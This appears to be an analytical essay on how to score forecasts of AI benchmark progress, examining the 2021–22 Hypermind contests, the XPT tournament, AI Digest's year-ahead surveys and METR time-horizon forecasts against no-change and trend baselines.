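Beating the trend on eight benchmarks out of ten is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Even if the benchmarks were independent, a forecaster with no skill, equally likely to win or lose on each, would do at least that well 5.5% of the time. They are far from independent, because a new training method can raise scores in coding, mathematics and computer use within months, and a forecaster who didn't expect it will forecast too low on all of them.

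If the results on every pair of questions have a correlation of ρ (rho), then n questions tell the scorer as much about average performance as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones would. With a correlation of 0.5, ten benchmarks are worth 1.8 independent tests, and a hundred are worth just under two.

The ECI exists because results on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Cotra relied on this when she wrote that her median for any other benchmark in the index that was still far from its ceiling was whatever her ECI forecast implied. The index then covered 37 benchmarks, and if we scored her on each of them, nearly all the results would follow from a single guess about the speed of progress.

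But the correlation isn't perfect. When Lee split the index by subject, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. So questions on different subjects add some information, and questions about revenue or public opinion probably add more than another coding benchmark would.

### Comparing errors in pairs

A paired comparison subtracts the forecaster's error from the baseline's error on each question, then averages the differences. This removes some of the luck, because a question that surprised everybody adds to both errors. Some luck remains, because a forecaster who always expects slightly more than the trend will beat the baseline on most questions in a year of fast progress and lose to it on most in a slow year.

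The invented results below are for three questions a year over four years. Positive numbers mean that the forecaster came closer than the baseline.

| Year | Differences, in points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6, 5, 7 | 6 |
| 2023 | 4, 5, 3 | 4 |
| 2024 | −3, −2, −4 | −3 |
| 2025 | 3, 4, 2 | 3 |

The forecaster was closer than the baseline by 2.5 points on average. The twelve differences have a standard deviation of 3.6. If the scorer treats them as independent, the standard error of the average is 3.6/√12, or 1.04, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 4.8 points. The interval excludes zero, so the forecaster appears to have beaten the baseline by more than luck.

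The results within each year are nearly the same, so the scorer effectively has four observations, the yearly averages. Their standard deviation is about 3.9, and dividing it by √4 gives a standard error of 1.94. With so few observations, the 95% interval is wide, running from −3.7 to 8.7. The forecaster may be better than the baseline, but these results can't establish that.

A bootstrap gives a similar result with fewer assumptions. The scorer draws a new set of results at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, calculates the average, and does this thousands of times. When each set is made of twelve individually drawn questions, the forecaster has no lead in about 1% of the sets. The scorer can instead draw four whole years, which keeps each year's three questions together. For example, drawing 2022, 2024, 2024 and 2025 gives an average lead of only 0.75 points. The forecaster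 has no lead in 19 of the 256 equally likely draws, or 7%. Even 7% is too low, because four years are too few to show how much results vary from year to year.

More questions per year would hardly help this forecaster. If the yearly averages kept the same mean and spread, the confidence interval would exclude zero only after about twelve years of forecasts.

For a survey that covers a single year, the scorer can resample by topic instead, keeping all the coding questions together, all the revenue questions together, and so on. This shows whether the result depends on one topic, but not how the same forecasters would have done in a year when AI progressed at a different speed.

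## Scoring the forecasting contests of 2021 and 2022

Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened its Hypermind contest in August 2021. Entrants had until the end of September to give probability distributions for the best score that would be reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Hypermind typically pays entrants according to a proper scoring rule. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four years, with larger payouts for the later dates. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so the average payout per person was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per question (one benchmark in one year).

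Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models, and the other two tested vision. Something Something v2 requires a system to recognise what is happening in a short video. Adversarial CIFAR-10 requires a system to classify small pictures altered slightly to fool it, so the benchmark measures robustness as well as ability.

MATH looked very hard at the time. The best score was 6.9%, and one person told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. Steinhardt thought the crowd's forecast of 52% by 2025 was surprisingly high.

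### The first year

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (robustness) | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals, while the two vision results fell within them. Robustness was the only benchmark on which AI fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested AI's abilities were improving faster than its safety.

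A no-change forecast of 6.9% on MATH would have missed by 43.4 points, which is more than the crowd missed by, though the contest is now mostly remembered for the size of the crowd's error. The crowd's skill against no change was 0.13 in points, or 0.26 in log-odds. On MMLU, the skill depends on the starting value. A common summary of the contest gives 44%, the score of GPT-3 without extra training. The benchmark's leaderboard also listed 48.9% for a model called UnifiedQA and 53.9% for a fine-tuned GPT-3, whose eligibility is less clear. The crowd beats a no-change forecast from all three starting values, with a skill of 0.56, 0.44 and 0.24 respectively.

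A trend line would not have helped in 2021. MATH had only one record score, so nobody could calculate a slope. On MMLU, the leaderboard's best score had not changed since 2020, so a line through the half-yearly records would have been flat.

On the vision benchmarks, we can partly compare the crowd's forecasts with a baseline of no change, even without knowing the starting scores. The crowd's video forecast was below the result, so it was closer than the baseline if the crowd expected any improvement. On robustness, the starting score cannot have been above the final 66.6%, because records don't fall. The baseline would have been closer than the crowd if the starting score was above 62.8%.

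The crowd narrowly won on MATH only because Google published its Minerva model, which scored 50.3%, on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. The best score on 29 June was still about 7%, so if the question had closed that day, a no-change forecast would have been almost exactly right and the crowd's forecast would have been nearly 6 points too high.

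Steinhardt considered whether the contest's design explained the errors. The prizes were small, and Hypermind's software limited how wide some distributions could be. But Eli Lifland, who entered the contest, said he had not reached the software's limit on MATH. He thought it 90% likely that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even with better software. On MMLU, he saw a 40% chance that wider distributions would have brought the result inside his 90% interval.

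Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Their software didn't limit how wide a range they could forecast. They gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026, and AI reached that score four years early. Low pay and awkward software therefore can't fully explain why forecasters underestimated progress.

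A base rate from other benchmarks might have given a better forecast. One reader of Steinhardt's review pointed out that the best score on Lambada, an earlier language benchmark, rose from 7.3% in the paper that introduced it to 49% within a year, almost the same jump as on MATH. But the reader chose this example after the result was known, and a fair base rate would have to include every new benchmark with a low first score, even those where scores stayed low. A more useful lesson is that the low best score on MATH in 2021 was weak evidence that the problems were beyond AI, because researchers had tried only a few models on them.

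### One jump, then the expected pace

The crowd's MATH forecasts for the later years were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. The predicted gain in percentage points grows from year to year. Although the crowd had no past data to fit a trend to, its forecasts are close to a straight line in log-odds, because the implied odds roughly double every year.

The actual odds grew nearly 14-fold in the contest's first year and 2.3-fold in the second, when the best score rose from 50.3% to 69.6%. The crowd's forecast of 21% for June 2023 was 48.6 points too low, and nearly all of that error came from the jump in 2022. Progress after the jump was only slightly faster than the crowd had predicted.

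The forecasts for later years still beat a forecast of no change. The 2021 crowd's MATH forecast for 2023 had a skill of 0.22. By 2025, AI had scored at least 97.3% on a 500-problem subset of the benchmark. If the full test would have given a similar score, the crowd's forecast of 52% for that year had a skill of about 0.50. The crowd correctly predicted large gains within four years from a starting score of 6.9%, but underestimated their size.

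### The second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his forecasts for June 2023, partly to encourage other AI researchers to publish theirs. Metaculus had the same questions, and Hypermind let its forecasters update until 14 August. The next table compares the mid-July medians with two baselines. One is the trend baseline, which is the log-odds line through the half-yearly records.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | Error | MMLU | Error |
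|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 3.4 | 82% | 4.4 |
| Metaculus | 74% | 4.4 | Similar to Steinhardt's | |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 5.5 | 72.5% | 13.9 |
| No change | 50.3% | 19.3 | 67.5% | 18.9 |
| Log-odds trend | 93.3% | 23.7 | 77.7% | 8.7 |
| Result | 69.6% | | 86.4% | |

On MATH, all three human forecasts were far closer to the result than either baseline. Steinhardt's skill was 0.82 against the no-change baseline and 0.86 against the trend baseline. The result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the Metaculus distribution was similar.

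The trend line failed because it had so little history. The record stood at 6.9% in June and December 2021 and at 50.3% in June 2022, so the whole slope came from Minerva. The line projects another gain of the same size in log-odds within a year. Dating the first score differently changes the forecast but doesn't make it accurate. A line that starts in March 2021, when MATH was released, gives 88%, and one that starts in August 2021, when the contest opened, gives about 95%.

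The trend line is an uninformative baseline here because it rests on only two past changes, one of them zero and the other enormous. The random-walk formula gives it an 80% interval from the existing record of 50.3% to almost 100%, while Steinhardt's interval ran from 55% to 90%. Beating the line's central forecast is therefore weak evidence that Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd knew something useful, and beating the forecast of no change is better evidence.

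The trend did better on MMLU, which had a longer history. It missed by 8.7 points, compared with 13.9 for Hypermind and 4.4 for Steinhardt. Hypermind's skill score was 0.26 against a no-change baseline and −0.60 against the trend. The result was also far outside Hypermind's forecast distribution, even though its forecasters had an extra month and Steinhardt had publicly said that their median looked too low.

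Steinhardt's win over the MMLU trend is less secure than his win on MATH. From the past results, he estimated that the score had been rising by about 1.2 points a month. Adding a year's growth at that rate to 67.5% gives 81.9%, nearly the same as his forecast. He chose the rate by eye from periods that gave between 0.8 and 2.5 points a month, so it doesn't come from a fixed rule. Still, a plausible straight line would have done about as well as he did.

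The ruling on MATH matters less. If Steinhardt had counted the higher-scoring method that broke the training-data rules, his forecast would have been about 6 or 7 points too low, but still much closer than the no-change baseline or the log-odds line.

Both 2023 records came from GPT-4, one with extra training on mathematics and one without. A forecaster who correctly predicted the next large model's ability was therefore likely to do well on both questions. Steinhardt warned that he had only two results to judge by.

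Sarma and colleagues conclude from these contests that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The evidence for a change among researchers is thin. Steinhardt had no registered forecasts from them for the first year, so it is unknown whether the same people would have done badly then. For the second year, he had his own two forecasts and an early look at the XPT experts' forecasts.

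### Adding up the sources of improvement

Steinhardt also published his reasoning, so we can check whether he was right for the right reasons. He and his research group spent about an hour on the two forecasts. For MATH, they asked why Minerva had done so well and which of its methods would be easy to improve.

Minerva, for example, wrote many solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer, which added almost 17 points to its score. Its developers estimated that a smaller version produced a correct solution within 256 attempts on at least 68% of problems. That was 25 points more than it scored by choosing the most common answer, so a better way of choosing could raise the score a lot. Steinhardt made a rough estimate like this for each possible improvement.

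| Possible improvement | Gain he considered plausible |
|---|---|
| Choosing better among many solutions | 8 points, at most 25 |
| Fine-tuning on more mathematical text | About 5 points |
| Training the underlying model more efficiently | About 4 points |
| Better prompting to reason step by step | 3 to 5 points, possibly 10 |
| A larger model | About 2 points |

The central estimates add up to about 23 points. His median forecast was a gain of 21 points, to a score of 71%, if a large organisation tried to improve on Minerva. He gave a one-in-four chance of a gain below 14 points and a one-in-five chance of more than 28.

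He then estimated the chance that nobody would make significant progress. Since the start of 2019, six papers had introduced a language model with broadly record-setting results, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or 18%. Major papers on AI for mathematics came out about 1.1 times a year by his estimate, which gives a 33% chance of none. Multiplying the two gives 6%, but he settled on 12% because a quiet year for one kind of paper is probably quiet for the other too, and developers of a new model might not test it on MATH.

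He also looked at the trend. By his calculation, the score had risen 2.9 points a month since the benchmark's release, and at that pace it would reach 85% by June 2023. But scores on other benchmarks had often jumped at first and then slowed, so he guessed that progress would continue at 60% of that pace, which again gave 71%.

That adjustment separates his forecast from a naive trend. He used the history of other benchmarks to discount a jump that had happened only once, and the list of possible improvements kept him from discounting it too much. Finally, he moved his median from 71% to 73% because Metaculus was at 74%, which increased his error from 1.4 points to 3.4.

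His list was only partly right about the causes. GPT-4 was probably larger and better trained than Minerva's underlying model, a difference worth about 6 points by his reasoning. He also estimated a gain of about 8 points from training the model on its own step-by-step solutions. He had expected step-by-step reasoning to help, but mainly through better methods of using a finished model.

The new record-holder was fine-tuned on 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion, so the increase Steinhardt had expected did not happen. He had not considered that a better system might use less data for this step, and he had forgotten that larger models usually get more data in their initial training. The largest item on his list, choosing better among many solutions, produced the gain of about 10 points that he excluded from the official result. Some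 of his errors cancelled out, so his total was more accurate than the individual estimates behind it.

On MMLU, his most useful step was to estimate what existing systems could score together. The official record of 67.5% belonged to Chinchilla, a general language model from DeepMind. Minerva was 20.1 points better on science and mathematics, which make up 19 of the 57 subjects. Combining the two would add 20.1 × 19/57, or 6.7 points, for a total of 74.2%. He thought somebody had about a 65% chance of training a single model with both strengths.

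This information was public, but a baseline that starts from the official record cannot use it. A few more likely improvements would have brought the score to about 79%, and continuing the historical trend from 74.2% at three-quarters of its pace gave 85%. His final median was 82%. Most of the gain came from better general models, as he had expected, though he slightly underestimated the benefit of larger-scale training.

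### Three years ahead

In July 2022, the Metaculus crowd also forecast that the MATH score would reach 83% in 2024 and 88% in 2025. Extending the log-odds line to June 2025 gives 99.96%. The score on the 500-problem subset was 97.3%, so the Metaculus forecast for 2025 was 9.3 points too low and the line was 2.7 points too high.

In log-odds, Metaculus instead did better than the line, with an error of 1.6 compared with 4.3. Metaculus implied that AI would still fail on 12% of the problems, over four times the actual share. The line implied that it would fail on about one in 2,600, against an actual share of about one in 37. So the line scored well in points mostly because any very high forecast looks close on that scale when the result is near 100%. A forecast of no change would have been about 47 points too low, and worse than Metaculus on either scale.

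### The XPT's AI questions

The XPT began in June 2022. Its 169 participants worked through four stages and stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities each group gave to four AI results, including the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad gold. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

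| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. For the three benchmarks, these probabilities are most naturally read as the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. A calibrated forecaster's probabilities would average 50% over many questions, because results would land in the upper and lower halves of the distribution equally often. Both groups were below 50% on all three benchmarks, so both expected too little progress.

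How much this counts against their calibration depends on how closely the three benchmark scores are linked. If the scores were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster with the superforecasters' probabilities would see results this high on all three only 0.13% of the time. If the scores always rose and fell together, it would happen up to 7.2% of the time. For the experts, the range is 2.3% to 21.4%. The upper figures are probably closer to correct, since a better general model raises all three scores. In that case, the experts' errors could easily be bad luck, but the superforecasters would have needed worse luck.

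The institute highlighted these benchmarks because the results were surprising, so the forecasters look worse here than they would on randomly chosen questions. But the comparison between the groups is fairer, because both answered the same questions.

In the first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% by 2024, although Minerva was already at 50.3% or about to reach it. They had raised their forecasts by the final stage, and at least one participant cited the failure of the Hypermind forecasts as a reason not to underestimate progress again. The eventual result was still in the top tenth of the superforecasters' distribution.

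In August 2023, Steinhardt feared that the XPT forecasters would do even worse than they eventually did. The XPT had asked about 2024 and 2030 but not 2023, so he used the latest Metaculus forecasts as a stand-in for the 2024 results. Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MMLU, the chances were 50% and 30%. The superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities of 9.3% for MATH and 7.2% for MMLU, so neither score exceeded their 95th percentile. Neither exceeded the experts' 95th percentile either.

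The gold medal was the largest surprise for both groups. In 2022 there was no series of AI scores at the Olympiad to extrapolate, so the alternative to a no-change baseline is a base rate. Three Olympiads took place between the end of the tournament and the medal. If the scorer counts ten earlier contests without an AI gold, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 21% chance (1 − 11/14) that AI would win gold in at least one of the three. With forty earlier contests, the chance is 7%. Both figures are well above the superforecasters' 2.3%, and the first also exceeds the experts' 8.6%. But nobody had entered a serious AI system in most of those contests, so the choice of how many to count is largely arbitrary.

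### Humans against two algorithms

The XPT is one of the few contests whose organisers compared people's forecasts directly with naive rules. The Forecasting Research Institute used two algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extrapolated the current trend.

The institute's summary doesn't specify how many years of data the trend algorithm used, whether it fitted a straight line on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale, or how the algorithms produced probabilities. Those choices can determine the result on a series like MATH, so the trend algorithm's score measures one particular rule rather than trend lines in general.

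Neither superforecasters nor experts beat either algorithm individually, and the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, the distance between the 50th and the 3rd percentile.

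The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, an improvement more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. Combining forecasts therefore mattered much more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. There was weak evidence that the combined forecasts beat the no-change algorithm, but none that they beat the trend.

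A median helps most when forecasters err in different directions, because their errors cancel out. It can't correct an error that most of them share, such as expecting too little progress on AI benchmarks.

The two groups were similarly accurate overall, but their relative accuracy also varied by subject. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

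In both fields, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did. AI progressed quickly and the climate technologies did not, so the AI experts were more accurate than the superforecasters and the climate experts were less accurate. The two groups of experts were different people, so this isn't evidence that one group was more skilled than the other. The results do suggest that the superforecasters were similarly cautious in both fields, and that their caution made their forecasts more accurate only where progress was slow.

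Pooling the subjects also favours the no-change rule. Suppose the rule beats a forecaster by 1 point on each of 34 slow-moving questions and loses to her by 5 points on each of four AI benchmarks. The rule wins overall, 34 points to 20, despite losing on every AI benchmark.

### The AI questions alone

The Forecasting Research Institute compares forecasters with algorithms only across all 38 questions together, but its other figures allow a partial comparison on AI alone. Both groups gave less than a 50% chance to scores as high as the actual ones on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, so their median forecasts were too low. If those medians were above the 2022 records, they were still closer to the results than a no-change forecast. On the Olympiad question, both groups also gave a higher probability than the no-change rule did. As groups, therefore, both almost certainly beat the no-change forecast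 on all four AI questions. This doesn't contradict the institute's finding, which concerns individual forecasters and all subjects.

Comparing the forecasts with a trend is harder, and the outcome is mixed. On MATH, the experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. They gave the actual score a probability of 21.4%, so it must have been between those two values. The log-odds trend line from 2022 reaches 99.5% by mid-2024. Measured in percentage points, the experts' median was closer to the actual score than the trend line was only if that score was below about 90%, which is near the middle of the possible range. Measured in log-odds, the experts' median was closer for any score in the range.

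On MMLU, the trend did better than the experts. The half-yearly records up to June 2022 give a central forecast of 85.4% for mid-2024. The result must have been at least 86.4%, because GPT-4 reached that score in 2023. Under the random-walk formula, the trend gives a 46% chance of scoring at least 86.4% and a 30% chance of scoring at least 90%. It therefore gives the actual result a higher probability than the experts did (25%) unless the score was above about 91%, and a higher probability than the superforecasters did (7.2%) unless it was above about 97%.

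Part of this advantage comes from the width of the baseline's distribution. Because the formula is based on only three past changes, it allows for almost any score between the existing record and 96%. That much uncertainty was reasonable in 2022, and the superforecasters gave too little probability to high scores. A forecaster could have improved on their distribution just by extending the trend line and leaving a wide range around it to reflect how little data there was.

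The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The institute had hoped to use the short-term scores to decide whose forecasts of long-term risk to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of those risks.

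## Scoring year-ahead forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Two years after the XPT closed, AI Digest asked volunteers to forecast only a year ahead, on five newer and harder benchmarks. Between 345 and 380 of the 421 respondents answered each question about the best score at the end of 2025.

The table compares their median forecast with a forecast of no change from the best eligible score at the end of December 2024. Errors are in percentage points, except on RE-Bench, where 0 is the performance of the code the AI starts with and 1 is that of a human expert's solution.

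| Benchmark | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Median's error | No-change error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (coding) | 62% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 18.9 | 0.62 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 45% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 37 | 0.46 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 | 0.74 |
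| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 | 0.96 |

The median forecast beat the no-change forecast on all five benchmarks. Adding up the errors on the four percentage benchmarks gives a skill of 0.67 in percentage points and 0.61 in log-odds, so the result doesn't depend on the scale. The median was too low on every benchmark except SWE-Bench, even though, as Epoch AI notes, these respondents probably expected faster progress than almost anyone else.

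Five wins out of five are weaker evidence than they seem because the results aren't independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on OSWorld and FrontierMath are strongly correlated with scores on the other three benchmarks. If every pair of results has a correlation of 0.5, the five benchmarks provide only as much evidence as 1.7 independent tests.

### What o3 changed

About three weeks into the survey, the o3 announcement raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and left three possible starting values for SWE-Bench.

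On SWE-Bench, the median forecast's skill against a no-change baseline depends heavily on the starting value. It is 0.73 from the old 55%, 0.62 from the eligible 62% and 0.23 from o3's 71.7%. On FrontierMath, the median was so close to the result that its skill is high from both starting values, at 0.98 from 2% and 0.96 from 24%.

That accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. According to Epoch AI, the median answer before the o3 announcement was about 30% below the final score, and the median answer afterwards was about 10% above it. The combined median almost exactly matched the result because the survey happened to include a suitable mix of early and late answers. If AI Digest had closed the survey in mid-December, the median would have been clearly too low. Both groups were still closer to the result than a forecast of no change from the score available when they answered, which was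 2% for the early group and 24% for the late group.

Epoch AI's reviewer also reacted too strongly to o3. In May 2025, the reviewer expected the year-end FrontierMath score to be clearly above 50%, and in hindsight thinks even a forecast of 75% would not have been unreasonable. About a quarter of the problems are undergraduate level, half are graduate level and a quarter are research level, so an AI that could solve most graduate-level problems might be expected to score around 75%. But these levels turned out to be a poor guide to which problems AI could solve, partly because AI can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument.

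### Did the median beat the trend?

All five benchmarks first appeared in 2024, so there was very little data for fitting a trend line. Pimpale and colleagues published trend forecasts for SWE-Bench and RE-Bench in early 2025, soon after the survey closed. OSWorld's developers reported a best score of 12.2% when they released the benchmark in April 2024. If that was still the record in June, the odds of solving a task grew 2.3-fold in the second half of 2024, and another year of growth at that rate would give a score of 64% at the end of 2025.

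At the end of 2024, FrontierMath had only two scores, 2% at its release in November and o3's 24% in December. Even if the scorer treats that jump as half a year of progress, a linear trend in log-odds reaches 99% by the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Result | Trend's error | Median's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| OSWorld | 64% | 72.6% | 8.7 | 12.6 |
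| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| FrontierMath | 99% | 40.7% | 58 | 0.7 |

The trend came slightly closer on SWE-Bench and OSWorld, and the median forecast came much closer on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The FrontierMath result proves little because the trend line is based on a single jump, as the MATH line was in 2022. The RE-Bench result is more meaningful because Pimpale and colleagues assumed fairly simple tools for their trend line, while some respondents may have allowed for better ones.

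On Cybench, a trend line starting from 45% would have beaten the median forecast in log-odds if it ended anywhere between 62% and 93%, which means the odds growing between 2-fold and 15-fold over the year. OSWorld's odds were growing about 5-fold a year at the time, so a Cybench trend line would probably have fallen within that range.

The survey is therefore good evidence that respondents foresaw large gains, but weak evidence that they foresaw anything a trend line would have missed.

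### The reasons respondents gave

Epoch AI's reading of the explanations a few dozen respondents gave for their answers suggests two causes for the miss on Cybench. Some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the problems looked instead of extrapolating existing scores. The difficulty of MATH had similarly impressed the 2021 forecasters. Other respondents expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a good result on a hacking test could bring unwelcome scrutiny.

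The companies did publish results. The winning score came from Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks it attempted, according to Planned Obsolescence. The respondents' theory about corporate incentives was plausible, but it moved their forecasts in the wrong direction. Extrapolating a trend avoids this kind of error because it doesn't rely on a theory about incentives.

The SWE-Bench forecast was too high for almost the opposite reason. Respondents noted that coding suits reasoning models, that companies work hard to raise this score, and that benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of an S-curve. Many therefore forecast a score near 90%, roughly where they thought the benchmark would top out.

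Epoch AI finds these arguments broadly right and is puzzled that the score stopped near 81%. Flawed problems don't seem to explain it, since other analyses estimate that between 5% and 10% of the problems have errors. But all the models Epoch AI has run have together solved only 87% of the problems, so the median forecast of 88% required a single system to do slightly better than all of them combined. Pimpale and colleagues' trend line produced almost the same error without using any of these arguments, so the respondents' reasoning seems to have led to about the same forecast as extrapolation.

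People who forecast high OSWorld scores saw the benchmark as a set of engineering problems that more effort would solve, while those who forecast low scores thought it depended on understanding images of a screen, a weakness of language models. Epoch AI thinks the second group overstated the difficulty, because an AI can do many of the tasks without using the graphical interface, which few people knew at the time.

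On RE-Bench, respondents in the middle of the range relied on past rates of improvement but extrapolated them in different ways, so their forecasts differed. Some respondents at the top of the range forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the highest scores considered possible in the survey's notes. They could have avoided this mistake by reading the notes, even without any knowledge of AI.

The respondents' stated uncertainty was about right. On each benchmark, between 70% and 87% of their 80% intervals contained the true value, and the average was 81%. Cybench had the lowest share, as expected, since its forecasts were the furthest off.

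### Did longer-term views help?

People who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores for 2025, but they were not more accurate. Their average accuracy score across the five benchmarks was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for people who gave later dates, on a leaderboard that runs from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI calculates that a gap at least this large would arise by chance 39% of the time. One year of benchmark results is not enough to tell which group had the better view of the 2030s.

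Ajeya Cotra, who answered before the o3 announcement, finished third on the leaderboard. She writes on Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. On Cybench, any overestimate was closer than the median forecast, which missed the actual score of 82% by 20 points. Scores can't exceed 100%, so an overestimate could miss by at most 18.

The same ceiling also means she could have overestimated by at most 27.4 points on OSWorld and 19.1 on SWE-Bench. A no-change forecast from the scores known when she answered would have missed by 48.1 and 25.9 points, respectively. Any overestimate on these benchmarks was therefore certain to beat a no-change forecast.

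### Provisional scores for 2026

The forecasts for 2026 resolve on 31 December, so every result below is provisional. The table gives the latest values available in early December. Where there are two plausible trends, it shows the range between them.

| Forecast | Starting value | Trend | Human forecast | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at 50% success (Cotra, January) | 4.8 hours | 20 to 40 hours | 24 hours | About 40 hours |
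| Doubling time of that horizon (Manifold traders, March) | 4.3 months | Same as starting value | 3.9 months | 3.6 months |
| Time horizon at 80% success (LEAP experts, spring) | 1.5 hours | 3.4 to 5.8 hours | 3.4 hours | At least 3.1 hours |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) (LEAP experts, late 2025) | 7% | None | 14% | At least 33% |
| FrontierMath, first three tiers (Cotra, January) | 40.7% | 60% | 80% | Probably 80% or more |

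### Cotra's 24 hours

When Cotra made her forecasts on 14 January, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon at 50% success, at 4 hours 49 minutes. She reasoned that the long-run trend would bring the record to just under 20 hours by the end of the year. The recent pace might have been faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th percentile was about 40.

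The size of that adjustment is the part of her forecast that required judgment, and other estimates of the recent pace were available. If growth continues from the release of Opus 4.5 in late November, Greenblatt's 135-day doubling time for 2025 gives 38 hours, and METR's 165-day doubling time since 2023 gives about 26. METR's revised doubling time of 131 days gives about 40 hours, but it came out two weeks too late for her baseline.

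On 5 March, seven weeks after making her forecast, Cotra (2026) called it much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. METR's set contained 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. She now guessed that the time horizon would be more than 100 hours at the end of 2026, if anyone could still measure it.

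She also had a reason to expect the trend to bend upwards. Nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and a project that takes years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. Once AI systems can reliably do the pieces, teams of them might handle projects of almost any length. A METR colleague suggested measuring how long a task takes a large human team instead of one person. If that is the better measure of difficulty, the usual time horizon could start to grow faster than exponentially. Cotra thought dividing up projects would probably not work fully, since planning how to divide a six-month project might take two months.

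The results so far fit her first forecast better than her second, since Faisal reports that the horizon in METR's November update is a working week, or roughly 40 hours.

Cotra's forecast of 24 hours is too low by a factor of 1.7 when scored against 40 hours. A no-change forecast is too low by a factor of 8.3, the long-run trend by 2, and the 165-day trend by 1.5, while Greenblatt's pace is almost exactly right. Cotra was right to adjust the long-run trend upward, but she didn't adjust it enough. Her revised guess of 100 hours is too high by a factor of 2.5, so for now it is worse than the forecast it replaced. She may have reacted too strongly to one striking model, as the survey respondents did after o3.

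These comparisons depend on how long the tasks really take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of those times. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The November result could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At 17 hours, the long-run trend would have beaten Cotra's original forecast, and at 92 hours her revised guess would have been nearly perfect.

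Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the growth between them. Cotra forecast fivefold growth from a starting point of 4.8 hours, and the reported growth is about eightfold. Comparing these multiples is more reliable than comparing hours, although METR's change of tasks during the year makes even the reported multiple approximate.

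### Forecasting the doubling time itself

AI Digest's survey for 2026 asks directly about the doubling time. Respondents had until 25 January, just before METR's revision, so the doubling time on the trend since 2023 was then 165 days, or 5.4 months.

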